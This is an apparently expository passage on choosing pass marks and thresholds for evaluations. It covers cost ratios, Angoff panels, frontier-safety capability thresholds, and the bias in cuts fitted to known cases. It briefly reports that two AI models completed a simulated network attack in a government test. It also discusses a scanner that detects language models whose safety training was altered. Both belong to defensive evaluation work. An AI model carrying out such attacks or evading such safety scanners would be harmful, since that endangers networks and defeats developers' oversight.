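Regulators use the rule in the middle row for new drugs because they want the company to prove its case. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applies a similar rule, analysing a benchmark result only if the score is at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline. One model scored 0.340 on 200 three-option questions, where guessing would average 0.333. Its margin was positive, but it failed because the margin was less than one percentage point and the rule required about 6.7. The choice among the three rows depends on how much harm false and missed flags would do, which can't be determined from the sign of a margin.

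### When zero is the best choice

Zero is the natural cut when someone must pick one of two models that cost the same and switching between them is free. The model with the higher score is then the best guess, however small the gap. If that guess is wrong because the models are nearly equal, little is lost.

A cut at zero also works well when the reference marks the absence of what is being measured. A classifier that does no better than guessing has shown no skill, and a drug that does no better than a placebo has shown no effect. The evaluator should still ask for an interval entirely above zero before accepting a claim of skill, as the FDA does for drugs.

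Zero is a sensible default when nobody can justify an allowance before the results arrive. It may be too strict or too lenient for a particular use, but an allowance chosen afterwards is worse, because whoever sets it already knows which models will pass. Zero is usually the wrong cut for compressed models, cheaper substitutes and other changes meant to preserve performance. For these, the evaluator needs to decide how much loss is acceptable and run a test large enough to detect it.

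## The view that the cut should follow from consequences or a judged standard

A cut at zero treats false flags and missed flags as equally bad, which they seldom are. An evaluator who sets a cut is deciding how many errors of each kind to accept, and the scores can't determine that. On this view, the cut has to be based on something outside the data, either the consequences of each error or the judgment of people who know what competent work looks like.

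Wrongly passing a model and wrongly flagging one both do harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the evaluation company Pattern Labs, describes these harms for tests of dangerous abilities. If a test fails to detect such an ability, a developer may release a harmful model. If the test is too strict, it needlessly holds back useful models, and people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears.

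### The cost rule

The *standard* is the level that a model must truly exceed, and q is the probability, given everything the evaluator knows, that the model is at or below it. C_false is the loss from a false flag, C_missed is the loss from a missed flag, and a correct verdict has zero loss.

- A flag is wrong only if the model is above the standard, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_false.
- A pass is wrong only if the model is at or below the standard, so its expected cost is q × C_missed.

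The evaluator should flag when a flag costs no more than a pass, that is, when (1 − q) × C_false ≤ q × C_missed. Rearranging gives the rule:

flag if q ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed flag is nine times as bad as a false one, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. To check this, take 100 models that each have a 0.10 probability of deserving a flag. Passing them all produces about ten missed flags with a weight of 9 each, and flagging them all produces about 90 false flags with a weight of 1 each. Both totals are 90, so passing and flagging are equally bad at a probability of 0.10.

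Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to put either in dollars. The table converts several ratios into probabilities and then into the score a model needs. The last column uses the normal curve and assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the model except its score.

| Cost of a missed flag, if a false flag costs 1 | Flag from a probability of | Score needed to pass, relative to the standard |
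|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.90 | 1.28 standard errors below |
| 1 | 0.50 | At the standard |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 standard errors above |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.28 standard errors above |
| 39 | 0.025 | 1.96 standard errors above |

If the two errors are equally bad and the standard is set at zero margin, this is the zero-margin rule. Drug regulators' demand that the whole 95% interval lie above zero makes sense if approving a useless drug is about 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one. Regulators don't describe their rule that way, but anyone who adopts it for AI models accepts roughly that ratio. In the example with 200 items, the margin of 0.04 is 1.27 standard errors above zero, almost exactly at the cut for a nine-to-one ratio.

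### What the rule needs

The probability has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in ten of the models given a probability of 0.10 must be at or below the standard. Suppose an evaluator's standard error is half what it should be, a fault within the range Messing found in typical evaluation pipelines. A model that seems to be two standard errors above the standard is then only one above it, and its probability of falling short is 16%, not the 2.3% the evaluator calculates. If a wrong pass counts nine times as much as a wrong flag, the rule flags models whose probability of falling short is above 10%, so the evaluator passes a model that the rule would flag.

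People also have to agree on how bad each kind of error is, but the errors often affect them differently. A false flag causes the developer delay and lost sales, while most of the harm from a missed flag may fall on strangers. If the developer considers a missed flag three times as bad as a false one and a regulator considers it nineteen times as bad, they will disagree about every model whose probability of deserving a flag is between 0.05 and 0.25. More testing may move a model out of that range, but it won't bring the two ratios closer.

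The rule also assigns the same harm to a model just below the standard as to one far below it. If the harm grows with the shortfall, the simple fraction no longer applies, and the evaluator has to weight each possible level of true performance by the harm at that level.

The rule also cannot supply the standard. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) suggest basing it on how people will use the model. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each. Where no error is tolerable, they count a question as passed only if all 100 answers are right. They suggest requiring 90 right answers where human-level error is acceptable, and 51 where users will ask several times and take the majority answer. With one common form of prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30%, 36% and 47% of the questions at these three standards. Guessing supposedly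 passes 25%, and GPT-4o's lead over guessing was statistically clear at the two looser standards but not at the strictest.

The 25% baseline applies to a guesser that picks one answer per question and repeats it 100 times. A guesser that picked a new answer each time would pass almost no questions at any of the three levels, so the comparison with chance is less informative than the spread from 30% to 47%.

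### How examiners judge a standard

Many examination boards set pass marks with the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of judges, usually experienced members of the profession, first agrees on a description of a barely competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every item in the examination, the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score the judge expects this candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of the judges' sums.

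Here is an invented examination with five items and three judges.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| **Sum** | **3.50** | **2.90** | **3.95** | **3.45** |

The pass mark is 3.45 out of 5, or 69%, so a candidate needs four right answers. If Judge B alone had set the mark, three would have been enough.

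The judges' individual marks run from 58% to 79%. Their standard deviation is 0.53 items, so the average of three judges has a standard error of 0.30 items, or about six percentage points. With twelve judges who disagreed as much, the standard error would be about three points. Panels usually discuss their differences, look at how real candidates answered and then estimate again, which tends to narrow the spread. But closer agreement doesn't prove that the mark is right, since discussion can lead a panel to a shared mistake.

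An Angoff pass mark applies only to the set of items the judges rated. If the board replaces item 1 with a harder question, the judges' estimate for that item falls and so does the pass mark, which keeps the standard roughly constant from one version of the examination to the next. Applying the same percentage to other questions loses that adjustment.

### Human pass marks applied to models

Several studies from 2025 gave certification exams to language models and compared the results with the human pass mark. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 689 questions from the study guides for four exams. GPT-4o answered 82% correctly and Claude 3.7 answered 83%, both above the 70% pass mark.

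The usual pass mark is 70% for two of the exams, which supplied 589 of the questions. The body that runs the other two has no fixed mark, because it adjusts for the difficulty of each version. On one of those two, GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right, or 78%. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%, so even if 70% were the correct mark, the result would not settle whether the model is above or below it.

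Xiong and colleagues add that only 34% of candidates passed one of the exams in spring 2024. That figure doesn't measure the same thing as the models' 86% and 87%, because the candidates sat the real exam and the models answered practice questions from a study guide.

A deeper problem is that a pass mark for people relies on abilities the exam doesn't test. As Xiong and colleagues point out, human candidates who pass also bring field experience and judgement. A person who can answer 70% of the written questions can almost certainly read a building plan. Both models answered only four of the nine questions that referred to a figure. Nine questions are too few for a precise estimate, and they make up only 1.3% of the total, so a model that could read no drawings would still pass comfortably. An Angoff panel imagines a barely competent human with a familiar pattern of strengths and weaknesses,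 so its estimates are a poor guide to a system with a different pattern.

Sometimes a human exam's pass mark can't be converted into a percentage of right answers. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The association requires 300 points out of 500 but keeps the weighting of the questions secret, so the paper had to substitute a percentage of right answers. It uses 85% in one place (citing an exam-preparation website), 66 to 83% in another, and 83.3% as the "definite pass" line for most of the results. On the US privacy law exam, nine models pass at 66%, seven at 83.3% and six at 85%.

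Neither study shows that its models are incompetent. Xiong and colleagues warn against equating high scores with professional competence, and recommend the models as aids to professionals. For that use, an evaluator would do better to ask a panel which errors a supervising professional would catch, and base the standard on its answer.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for managing severe risks. A *capability threshold* in a framework is the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Higher scores indicate more of the dangerous ability, so a score at or above the cut gets a flag.

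Gekker and colleagues recommend deriving the threshold from the decision it will inform. The evaluator asks who will use the result and for what, describes the attackers and targets of concern, identifies the abilities that would make a critical difference to those attackers, and then sets the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. They want everyone to agree on that level at the design stage, because a dispute does far less damage at that point than during the final assessment.

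Their example is software developers who work at critical infrastructure and might attack it from inside. An AI system reaches the threshold if it can write code that, 10% of the time, spreads through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. They offer the 10% as a working assumption and don't derive it from the harm an attack would do.

Even when the threshold is agreed, the test needs enough attempts to detect a system that reaches it. A system that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence of safety. It takes 29 attempts before the chance of such a system failing every one drops below 5%.

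Few frameworks are as specific as this example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. None stated the risk the company would accept as a combination of severity and probability, both of which the cost rule needs, and most defined their thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's framework, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept.

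### Two models and one simulated attack

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every company and argues for them using two models released in April 2026. Both had carried out a complete simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI classified its model, GPT-5.5, as "High" in cyber risk under its framework, and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so the results for its model, Mythos Preview, triggered nothing under that framework. Anthropic may still have taken precautions outside it, since *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) mentions that cyber defenders were promised a head start when Mythos appeared.

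The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the 32-step simulation. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anterola and colleagues' counts come from two different rounds of testing.

| Source | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's earlier round, as Axios and The Decoder report it | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
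| AISI's later round | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

They compare the earlier figure for GPT-5.5 with the later one for Mythos, which AISI says belongs to a newer version of the model, and conclude that Mythos substantially exceeded GPT-5.5 on this test. Within a single round the gap is smaller, and ten attempts per model are too few to establish it. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least as wide as six against three would occur about 37% of the time, and one at least as wide as six against two would occur about 17% of the time.

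Other evidence on how similar the models are is mixed. Axios reports that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of hacking puzzles. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The mixed counts don't undermine the main argument, because both models completed the attack at least twice in each round and only one company had a threshold to cross.

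The lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is a completion rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and the number of attempts fixed in advance. To prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the verdict, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. This requirement still flags any model that succeeds at least once, because one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a 95% interval that starts at 0.25%.

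This makes the number of attempts part of the cut. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of a flag with ten attempts and an 87% chance with 40. Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly because a positive number, such as 5%, is easier to dispute. But they would need a positive number to protect against a lucky success. For example, if they required the whole interval to lie above 10%, a model would need four successes in ten attempts to be flagged. In AISI's later round, Mythos would then get a flag and GPT-5.5 would not. A regulator who instead wanted proof that the rate was below 10% would flag every model tested ten times, even those with no successes, because zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%.

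### Judgements presented as numbers

Critics can fairly object that cuts of this kind are opinions expressed as numbers. Gekker and colleagues' 10% is a round figure, as is AusClinBench's 95% pass mark, and the nine-to-one ratio used above would be just as hard to prove. Stating a weak judgement as a number can also lead readers to trust it too much.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm from a model as the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success, minus the same product without AI. For a model like Mythos with public access, the estimate is $67.9 billion a year. They compare it with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total. They describe the inputs as their own illustrative assumptions and say that their lowest threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Although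 they begin from expected harm, they place that threshold where models went from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it.

Stelling and colleagues give the main reply to the objection. A company accepts some risk whether or not it says how much, but once it writes the level down, outsiders can challenge that level and see if the company later weakens it. Similarly, if an Angoff panel publishes each judge's estimates, a candidate who fails by one item can find out that Judge B would have passed her.

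The reply is much stronger when the number comes with its reasons and inputs, because a critic can change an input and see whether the verdict changes. Anterola and colleagues start from worldwide cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of that range, their estimate for public access falls to about $13.6 billion, still far above the $1 billion line. The verdict for access limited to vetted users depends on which value in the range is right, and they make no firm claim about it. A critic who rejects the $500 billion figure has good reason to dispute the verdict on vetted access, but would need to challenge other assumptions to overturn the one on public access.

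## The view that the cut should be fitted to known cases

A *fitted cut* is one that an evaluator computes from the scores of models already known to be good or bad. It is useful when a score has no familiar meaning, because consequences and expert judgement then help little. Suppose a scanner measures signals inside a language model and returns 3.8. Experts have no sense of what 3.8 means, so they can't judge whether it is acceptable. Knowing how much harm a bad model would do doesn't help the evaluator tell whether this model is bad. But the scores of the known models show roughly where the good and bad groups separate.

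### The case for fitting

When no outside standard exists, labelled cases are the best evidence of where good and bad divide, and the alternatives are usually worse. *PrognoScan* (Mizuno, Kitada and colleagues, 2009) describes a database for testing whether a gene's activity predicts how long cancer patients survive. It notes that researchers with no prior knowledge of a gene tend to split patients at an arbitrary point, such as the median, or try many cuts by hand. A systematic search at least follows a procedure that others can repeat. *The Univariate Flagging Algorithm (UFA)* (Sheth, Welsch and Markuzon, 2016) adds that the costs of different errors are often hard to quantify in medicine, so the cost rule often can't be used either.

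Sheth and colleagues also have evidence that fitting can find a real boundary. They used the records of 512 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 31% of whom died. For low body temperature, their algorithm tried about 50 cuts below the median, compared the death rate below each one with the rate among the middle half of patients, and kept the cut with the strongest difference. It chose 35.97°C. International guidelines define low temperature in sepsis as 36°C, a figure the algorithm did not use. For blood sodium, it chose 134.9, where the normal range starts at 135.

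The match was looser for phosphorus (4.5, where the normal range ends at 4.1) and for blood pressure (67.4 against 70). These four measurements are a small selection from the 218 the algorithm searched, so they show that fitting can recover a known boundary, but not how often it does.

### Three ways to fit a cut

Two quantities describe how well a cut separates known cases. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad cases that get a flag, and *specificity* is the share of good cases that pass. For example, five good models might score 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.62, and five bad ones 0.70, 0.64, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.40. Because the groups overlap, no cut gets all ten right, and three common methods give three different cuts.

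| Method | Cut | Bad models flagged | Good models passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest J | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| No false flags among the known good models | 0.61 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Midpoint between the two group averages | 0.67 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |

The evaluator can try every possible cut and keep the one with the highest **Youden's J**, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for a test that does no better than random selection, according to *ChatGPT-Enhanced ROC Analysis (CERA)*, which describes a web tool for choosing cuts. When the two groups are the same size, accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a J of 0.8 means that nine of the ten models are classified correctly.

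Maximising J involves a judgement about how serious the two errors are. Missing 10% of the bad cases lowers J by as much as flagging 10% of the good ones, however many there are of each. If one case in ten is bad, a missed flag therefore counts nine times as much as a false flag. Someone who maximises J on such data has accepted the nine-to-one ratio from the previous section, perhaps without noticing.

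The evaluator can set the cut by choosing a tolerable rate of false flags on known good cases. With only five good models, the strictest choice is to put the cut just below their lowest score. None of the five is then flagged, but the true rate of false flags is still above zero. A sixth good model of the same kind is as likely as any of the others to score lowest, so it has about a one in six chance of being flagged. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 known good models. This method needs no known bad cases, which is useful when they are rare, but it doesn't control the rate of missed flags.

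The simplest method is to put the cut midway between the two groups' average scores. The good models average 0.786 and the bad ones 0.554, so the cut is 0.67. This works well when both groups have a similar, symmetrical spread and the two kinds of error are equally serious. However, it is sensitive to extreme scores. If the worst model had scored 0 instead of 0.40, the cut would have dropped to 0.63, and the bad model at 0.64 would have passed.

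*CERA* also describes choosing the cut that minimises (1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)². *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test* (Reibnegger and Schrabmair, 2014) compared Youden's J with two other methods on simulated patients. All these methods use the known cases to choose the cut, so they share the problem described next.

### Ten models with useless scores

A fitted cut nearly always looks good on the cases used to fit it, because the evaluator chose it to do well on them. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for ten models, five good and five bad, whose scores are unrelated to their quality. The evaluator decides beforehand that higher scores are better, but chooses the cut after seeing the results.

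The cut starts above all ten scores and moves down past one model at a time. A running count goes up by 1 for each good model that now passes and down by 1 for each bad one. The count starts and ends at 0 and always equals five times J, so the best J is the count's highest point divided by 5.

There are C(10,5) = 252 possible orders of five good and five bad models, all equally likely when the scores are useless. To find how many of them reach a height of k, take any order that does and swap good for bad in every step after the count first reaches k. The count would have gone from k down to 0, so it now goes from k up to 2k. Each order that reaches k corresponds to exactly one sequence that ends at 2k, and such a sequence has 5 + k steps up and 5 − k steps down. There are C(10, 5 − k) of these. Mathematicians call this argument the *reflection principle*, and it gives:

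probability that the best J is at least k/5 = C(10, 5 − k) / C(10, 5)

| Best accuracy on the ten models | Number of orders | Chance of at least this accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 | 100% |
| 60% | 90 | 83% |
| 70% | 75 | 48% |
| 80% | 35 | 18% |
| 90% | 9 | 4% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.4% |

The best accuracy averages about 65%, even though the scores contain no information. On ten new models, the same cut would average 50%. Nearly one evaluator in five could report an accuracy of 80% or more.

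This gets worse if the evaluator also decides afterwards whether high or low scores are better. The average best accuracy then rises to 73%, and the chance of reaching 80% doubles to 36%. If the evaluator instead keeps the direction fixed but tries ten unrelated useless scores, there is an 86% chance that at least one reaches 80%. Adding more cases helps only slowly. With useless scores and a fixed direction, the average best accuracy is still 59% for 40 models and 56% for 100, and it falls to 52% for 1,000.

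Near-perfect agreement with the fitted cases is still some evidence that the score works. Agreement was 90% for the invented models in the earlier table, and useless scores would reach that only 4% of the time. But 80% agreement on ten models is weak evidence that the score works and even weaker evidence that the cut is in the right place.

### The search for the smallest p-value

Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to the method used in a breast cancer paper, which was to try every possible cut on a tumour marker and keep those that best separated the patients' outcomes. He argued that the best fit to one sample was the wrong aim, since researchers want to know about patients in general. The method was also bound to overstate the marker's importance, and it made the p-value invalid. Researchers had noticed that different studies found different "optimal" cuts,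 but he thought they had overlooked that chance would produce different cuts even in samples from the same population. He advised defining the cuts before examining the data.

Seven years later the practice was still common. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, calls it the minimum p-value method and sets out its steps:

1. Take each observed value of the marker in turn as a cut, and split the patients into a high and a low group.
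2. Test whether the two groups differ in survival, and note the p-value.
3. Call the cut with the lowest p-value "optimal" and report that p-value.
4. In most cases, enter the resulting high-or-low label into a larger model alongside other predictors.

When the marker has no effect, about 40% of such searches still end in a "significant" result, not the 5% that readers expect. The last step carries this bias into the larger model, where the marker can appear more important than established predictors that nobody has optimised this way.

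Statisticians can correct the p-value for the search. The correction that PrognoScan applies is:

corrected p = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

Here z is the normal score that matches the smallest p-value (1.96 for a p-value of 0.05), φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range where the search tries no cut. PrognoScan sets ε at 0.1. For a smallest p-value of 0.002, z is 3.09 and the formula gives a corrected p-value of about 0.045. This fits Altman's warning that a reported 0.002 really corresponds to about 0.05.

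Altman recalculated some published results in the same way. Dettmar and colleagues had reported p-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two breast cancer markers, and the corrected values were 0.29 and 0.06. But a skin cancer marker with a reported p-value below 0.001 was still significant after correction, with a p-value below 0.025.

*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (Donnini, Bellan and colleagues, September 2026) shows the effect in a re-analysis of one set of data. It followed up a claim that the activity of the gene TMEM164 predicts survival in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The claim rested on a single database and a split at an unstated cut. Donnini and colleagues searched for the best cut in three separate groups of patients, then corrected for the search. The hazard ratio in the table is the death rate among patients with high gene activity divided by the rate among those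 with low activity.

| Patients | Position of the fitted cut | Hazard ratio | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 (CGGA-693, China) | About the median | 1.83 | 0.0041 | 0.094 |
| 73 (CGGA-325, China) | 67th percentile | 1.79 | 0.0295 | 0.498 |
| 153 (TCGA, North America) | 25th percentile | 0.71 | 0.0825 | 0.700 |

Anyone with only the first group could have published a hazard ratio of 1.83 and a p-value of 0.004. The other groups had their best cuts elsewhere, and in the third the fitted split made high activity look protective. When Donnini and colleagues used the full measurements, they found no significant association in any of the three groups and no sign of a threshold. A modest effect remains possible, because the combined hazard ratio is 1.11 for each standard deviation of gene activity, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.61. They also did not register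 an analysis plan in advance, although they report all three groups and the results that go against them.

### How far fitted cuts miss

The p-value matters for deciding whether a marker works at all, but an evaluator with a working test worries that a fitted cut exaggerates the test's accuracy. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, measured this by simulating tests of known accuracy. They chose the cut with the highest J in each simulated study and compared the apparent accuracy with the truth. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the apparent values were about 90% in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the score distribution made little difference to the error.

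Researchers ran a similar simulation in 2021 using 13,255 people's scores on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire on which higher scores suggest depression. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and fitted a cut to each sample by maximising J. In the whole database, the best rule was to flag people who scored 11 or more.

| People in each sample | Samples that found the true best cut | Range of fitted cuts | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
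|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 5 to 17 | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 35% | 6 to 16 | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 53% | 6 to 14 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 71% | 8 to 13 | 1.4 points |

Missing the best cut by one point may do little harm. The wide range of possible cuts is more troubling, because two teams that each test 100 people could, by chance, recommend cuts of 5 and 17 for the same questionnaire. Larger samples reduce the overestimate of sensitivity faster than they reduce errors in choosing the cut. At 500 people, estimated sensitivity is within two percentage points of the true value on average, but almost half of the samples still give the wrong cut.

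Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, repeated the exercise with another questionnaire and got much the same results. They used data from 44,503 people in 100 studies and a protocol published beforehand. Fitted cuts overstated sensitivity by 6.4 points in samples of 100 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000, while specificity stayed within one point of its true value.

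Sensitivity is affected more because only about 10% of the people in the data had major depression. A sample of 100 therefore contains about ten cases, and each one changes sensitivity by about ten percentage points. An AI evaluator with 500 acceptable models and ten unacceptable ones has the same problem, because the rate of missed flags is estimated from only those ten. Adding more acceptable models will not make that estimate more precise.

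Small studies of this kind are common. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 people and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies, the fitted cut differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended their own cut for their study population. Studies this small would often find a different cut by chance, though some populations may need one.

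### A scanner fitted to the models it judged

The AMS scanner presented in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) has this difficulty. Its score measures how many standard deviations separate a model's internal signals for harmful and harmless requests. A high score is meant to show that the model's safety training is intact. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated critical below 2.0. Messenger set these cuts at the midpoints between groups of models, using the same 14 models that the scanner then judged.

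By the scores in the paper's main table, the cuts classify 11 of the 14 models correctly, or 79%. One standard model, at 1.39, and two models with altered safety training, at 4.54 and 5.45, are on the wrong side of 3.5. A chart in the paper shows every cut from 3.5 to 4.5 as 100% correct, which contradicts the table, where any cut in this range misclassifies the same three models. Messenger does warn that the chart measures agreement with the calibration data, not accuracy on new models.

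To get a fairer estimate, Messenger used *leave-one-out cross-validation*, classifying each of the 14 models with cuts recomputed from the other 13. Accuracy fell to 71%, or 10 of 14. The 95% interval, about 45% to 88%, includes the 50% accuracy that would come from passing every model, since seven of the 14 are labeled "pass".

The pass cut moved between 2.97 and 4.55 depending on which of the 14 models was left out, so a new model with a score of 4 would pass in some cases and get a warning in others. This is a serious weakness in the cut, but the score may still be informative. A cut between 4.54 and 4.55 gets 12 of the 14 models right. If the scores were useless, there would be only a 2.7% chance that any cut did this well, by the reflection principle with seven models in each group.

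The scores are also imprecise. Each model has three scores, one for each safety-related distinction, and each score comes from only 16 pairs of prompts. For each score, Messenger resampled the 16 pairs with replacement 1,000 times and recomputed the score each time. Of the 42 resulting intervals, 26 include the 3.5 cut and 14 include the 2.0 cut. The median interval is 3.36 wide, more than twice as wide as the warning band. The intervals don't include the uncertainty from fitting the cut, because 3.5 was held fixed.

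The scores also tend to be too high, for much the same reason that fitted cuts look too accurate. AMS finds the direction in the model's internal signals that best separates the two kinds of prompt, then measures the separation on the same prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reported score of 8.37 is above its own 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. Requiring the lower end to exceed 3.5 would flag both altered models that had passed, but also four of the six standard models that had passed. This is worthwhile if a missed flag is more than twice as bad as a false one. These counts come from the same 14 models used to set the cut, so the balance could be different on new models.

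Fitting the cut to known cases also depends on those cases being labeled correctly. The standard model that scored 1.39 complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate test, so its low score may be right and its label wrong. Messenger makes this point about two of the four errors in the cross-validation. The point is reasonable, but an evaluator who reconsiders only the labels that disagree with the cut will make the cut look better than it is. The depression questionnaires have the same problem. Levis and colleagues report that the best cut on their questionnaire was 10 when trained interviewers made the diagnosis with a flexible interview, and 8 when the diagnosis came from a fully scripted one.

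### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

A cut chosen after the results are known is called *post hoc*. A fitted cut is post hoc only for the cases used to fit it, so the remedies are to test it on other cases or to correct for the search over possible cuts.

**Held-out data** are cases that the evaluator uses only to test the cut, not to choose it. They remove the exaggeration completely if the evaluator tests on them only once. In the example with ten useless scores, testing the cut on ten new models lowers the chance of an accuracy of 80% or more from 18% to about 5%. An evaluator who refits the cut after a disappointing result and tests it on the same cases has started fitting to them too.

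Holding out cases leaves fewer for choosing the cut. In the 2021 simulation, going from 1,000 people to 500 reduced the chance of finding the best cut from 71% to 53%. There also have to be enough held-out cases to give a useful estimate of accuracy. With 100 of them and a true accuracy of 84%, the standard error is still 3.7 percentage points.

Cross-validation avoids this loss by using each case for both fitting and testing, in different rounds. Sheth and colleagues used a ten-part version on their sepsis patients and predicted 77.5% of outcomes correctly, compared with 69% for predicting that everyone survives. Such a result measures the fitting procedure rather than one particular cut. AMS's 71% comes from 14 slightly different pairs of cuts, none of which has to equal the published 3.5 and 2.0.

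Cross-validation also cannot show how well the cut will work on models unlike those in the collection. Messenger acknowledges this and says a proper test would need an independent set of models for setting the cuts, newly written prompts, and a much larger and more varied population of models to judge.

Leeflang and colleagues examined leave-one-out and two other ways to reduce the bias: assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution, and smoothing the curve that shows sensitivity and specificity at each cut. These methods gave less biased results, but they did worse when their assumptions were false. All needed many cases to give a reliable cut.

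**Corrected p-values** test only whether the score is related to the outcome at all. The correction does not reduce the exaggeration in the hazard ratio of 1.83 from the glioblastoma data, nor does it show that the cut is in the right place. Altman noted in 1991 that no equivalent adjustment existed for the estimated difference between the groups.

The correction also covers only the cuts tried within one test. PrognoScan applies it, but runs 152 tests across its datasets for the gene MKI67, a well-known marker of tumour growth. About eight of those would be significant by chance. In fact 52 were, far more than chance would explain even though some datasets share patients. For the gene SIX1 in breast cancer, 5 of 28 tests were significant, and three of the five came from a single group of patients. A user who saw only the best of those results would be misled, even though its p-value had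 been corrected for the choice of cut.

**Freezing the cut** means fixing it in writing after the fitting and applying it unchanged to every new case. It then counts as pre-specified for those cases, and as long as nobody moves it, the evaluator's later hopes cannot influence it. But a frozen cut can be consistently wrong on cases that differ in kind from those used to fit it.

In *FREA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had chemists label 751 proposed reactions as feasible or infeasible, then tested AI systems on the same task. For systems that give a score, they had set the cut beforehand on separate, computer-generated examples. One of these systems, Chemformer, did well on reactions from laboratory records, with a J of about 0.40. On computer-generated reactions that the chemists had labelled, its J was about zero, which is no better than guessing.

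The score was better than that result suggests. Given one feasible and one infeasible reaction from the computer-generated group, Chemformer ranked the feasible one higher 67% of the time. The verdicts failed largely because of where the cut was. At their frozen cuts, Chemformer and a similar system accepted about 95% or more of the feasible reactions from laboratory records, but no more than a third of the feasible computer-generated ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that such systems, which learn from recorded reactions, may penalise anything that departs from them. The exact figures are uncertain because the computer-generated group had only 33 feasible reactions, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

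Yu and colleagues advise users to set the cut on separate data that represent the intended use. For each kind of use, experts must then label two sets of new cases, one to set the cut and one to test it, because the same cases can't be used for both.

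## Changing a pass mark after the results are known

A fitted cut comes from the data, so an evaluator can check it on other data. In other cases, the evaluator sees the results and then changes the pass mark for a reason that doesn't depend on them, such as the harm a wrong answer could do. The reason may be sound, but the evaluator already knew which verdict it would favour.

### How AusClinBench raised its pass mark

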